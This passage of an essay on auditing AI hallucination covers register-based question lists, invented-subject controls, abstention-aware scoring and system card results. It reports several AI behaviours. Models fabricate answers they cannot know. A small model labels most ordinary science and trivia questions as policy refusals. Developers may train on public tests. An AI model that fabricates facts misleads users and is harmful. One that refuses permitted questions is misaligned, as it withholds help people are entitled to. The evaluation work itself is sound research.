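The first average also gives developers little reason to improve the weaker scores. Raising the American score by 10 points would add 7.8 points to the average, while raising the scores of all five other continents by 10 points would add only 2.2.

Even when continents are weighted equally, a continent's score can hide gaps between its countries. Of ListQA's 285 African questions, only five are about Ethiopia and three about Nigeria. An auditor could weight countries by population or by number of users, and each choice would suit a different purpose. Publishing the score and number of questions for each group is best, because readers can then apply their own weights.

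### An audit in five steps

**The list should come from outside Wikipedia.** OpenAlex could supply scholars, World Bank tables could supply national statistics, and civil or professional registers could supply schools, licensed doctors or local officials. The list should contain the answers as well as the names. No such list is complete, so the auditor should state what it omits. Questions about private people should stick to professional facts that the register already makes public, such as the biology professor's department rather than her hometown.

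The auditor sorts the subjects on the list by whether Wikipedia has no article on them, a short one or a full one. The auditor then divides them further by region and gender, and draws the same number at random from each combination. Asking every question in several languages tests the effect of language on the same subjects. Each question also needs a detail that identifies the subject, since English Wikipedia alone has articles on eight Colorado Rivers. Many registers record only two genders, so an audit that covers non-binary people would need a separate list, preferably one based on how people describe themselves.

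**Tests should include invented subjects as controls.** These show how readily a model answers when it can't know anything, but only if the wording doesn't reveal which subjects are invented. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixed 960 answerable questions with 240 that were about invented subjects or had no single supported answer. The researchers trained a simple program to distinguish the two kinds using only letters and words. Given one question of each kind, it would identify which was which about 98 percent of the time, partly because words such as "observatory" and "festival" were more common in the unanswerable questions. A model could decline to answer because of the same cues, without recognizing that it lacked the answer. Auditors can reduce this risk by putting real and invented names into otherwise identical questions and running a similar program on the questions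 before the test.

**Tests should count right answers, fabrications and abstentions separately.** In HalluLens, of the short questions they answered, Llama 3.1 8B got 48 percent wrong and GPT-4o 45 percent. But Llama declined 83 percent of the questions and GPT-4o only 4 percent, so Llama answered 9 percent of all questions correctly and GPT-4o 53 percent. Wrong answers that match an earlier edition of the register should be counted separately too, because they are probably outdated rather than fabricated. Refusals on policy grounds also need their own category. In Know2Guess, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, labeled 67 percent of its replies as policy refusals, though the questions were ordinary ones about subjects such as science and trivia.

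**Report intervals and the worst group.** For a rate *r* measured on *n* independent questions, an approximate 95 percent interval is

$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

A fabrication rate of 30 percent on 100 questions could reflect a true rate from about 21 to 39 percent. An auditor needs about 350 questions per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30 and 40 percent. Several questions about one person provide less information than the same number about different people, because a model that lacks information about the person is likely to miss them all.

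The worst group's score can overstate its true rate by chance. Three levels of coverage, six regions and two genders make 36 groups. If the true rate were 30 percent in every group and each were tested with 100 questions, the worst group would typically show about 40 percent. The auditor should therefore test the worst group again with new questions before reporting its rate.

### Making abstention count

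Some users of a test will want a single score, and plain accuracy rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule with a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (An earlier preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints this as 2.) If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

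$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a model that is 80 percent likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 percent likely loses 0.2. Plain accuracy is the case where *t* is 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale, on which the expected score is *p* − *t*.

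The two models described earlier know the same 400 answers on a 1,000-question test. With *t* at 0.75, the model that declines the other 600 questions keeps its 400 points. The model that guesses at all 600 and gets 30 right scores 430 − 3 × 570, or −1,280.

Kalai and colleagues also want the rule stated in each question, so that a model can adjust to the penalty. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four still scored below zero. Each would have done better by declining every question.

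Smaller models may ignore the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20 percent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91 percent. Even with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. These models were responding to the wording rather than to the penalty for a mistake. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer.

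Real users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues point out, so an audit should also test ordinary questions that don't state one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems that answer with retrieved documents this way. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, equivalent to a threshold of 0.8, but doesn't tell the systems about the rule.

A threshold score can't replace the separate counts. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about well-covered people and gets 70 right and 10 wrong, then is asked 100 questions about thinly covered people and gets 20 right and 5 wrong. At *t* = 0.75, it scores 40 points on the first group and 5 on the second. The second score is lower even though the model fabricated less about that group, and only the counts show that the difference comes from abstention.

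### What recent tests and laboratories report

Some 2026 benchmarks already include parts of such an audit. Robertson and colleagues separate abstentions from mistaken descriptions, and Jung and Gonen test models on invented subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares 200 subjects at each of three levels of popularity, measured by the number of Wikidata statements about them. From the least to the most popular, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24 to 39 percent, while its precision rose only from 76 to 79 percent. DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose from 26 to 36 percent and its precision from 51 to 63 percent. GPT-5.4 gave less complete information about obscure subjects but was almost as accurate, while DeepSeek was less complete and less accurate, a difference that a single combined score would have blurred.

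Know2Guess shows why a test needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable controls. On the controls alone, Qwen3-8B would have ranked above Qwen3.5-9B, because it declined all of them and Qwen3.5-9B declined 92 percent. But Qwen3-8B also declined 36 percent of the answerable questions, compared with only 6 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, which would make Qwen3.5-9B much more useful.

AI companies publish their own test results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test with results by language, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card's findings. The test uses questions from ECLeKTic, which are based on Wikipedia articles and cover no African languages, so it leaves out many of the subjects and users this kind of audit is meant to reach.

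The same summary reports that Mythos Preview answered 60.1 percent of a set of hard factual questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9 percent. If the remaining 27 percent were wrong, the threshold rule with *t* at 0.75 would give it −20.9 points per 100 questions, although it had the highest accuracy of the models compared. (Nothing in the summary suggests that Anthropic told the models about such a penalty.)

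Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. This overall judgment doesn't show whether answers about Nigeria improved. To show where a model improved, a laboratory would have to publish its rates of right answers, fabrications and abstentions by region and language, and by gender for questions about people.

### What an audit costs

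People who can write and check questions are scarce, even for widely spoken languages. For *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models turn database entries into sentences, nine volunteers wrote reference sentences in their native languages. They produced 344 in Italian but only 142 in Spanish and 130 in English, because fewer qualified native speakers of those two languages were available. Finding people to check Amharic answers about a particular district would be harder, and an audit should budget to pay them.

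Using a language model as the judge is cheaper but can create a false gap between languages. Braslavski and colleagues took claims that people had labeled in English, translated the claims and evidence into Chinese, and ran their checker on them. The checker counted 53.9 percent of the claims as supported, while the human labelers had counted 61.7 percent. Part of the difference may come from the translation, but an error of this size could make a model look about 8 points less accurate in Chinese than it is. The problem may be worse in other languages, since most have far less training text than Chinese.

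Models are also poor judges when they rely on memory. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, asked 14 models whether passages in English and Chinese contained factual errors, and gave half credit for "uncertain". Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84 percent, but most others scored between 50 and 70 percent. A model that always replied "uncertain" would have scored 50 percent. A judge should therefore be given the register entry, and a fluent speaker should check a sample of its decisions in each language.

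Simple text matching is not a safe substitute for a model judge. On 240 hand-labeled English replies, Moon's main model judge agreed with the labels 97.1 percent of the time, while software that matched answers against a list of accepted names agreed 83.8 percent. Matching should work better for years and other numbers, but the reference figures need checking. Braslavski and colleagues found that Wikidata gave the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia gave 156.

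A register may also contain only three or four facts about each person. The auditor then has to include more people to get enough questions, and can't confirm or refute most of the claims in a long biography written by the model. Those claims belong in a separate "unsettled" category, because counting them as fabrications would penalize the least documented groups again.

Finally, developers may train on any public test, intentionally or not. Bang and colleagues limit this by generating 5,000 new questions for each test. A model's scores varied by only about one percentage point between runs. But the Wikipedia pages behind the questions remain public, and about 2.8 percent of the generated answers were wrong. Leaks matter even more for people about whom little has been written, since a published answer key could become the main source of text about them. An auditor could publish the method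 and the name of the register, keep the selected names private, and draw a new sample for each round.
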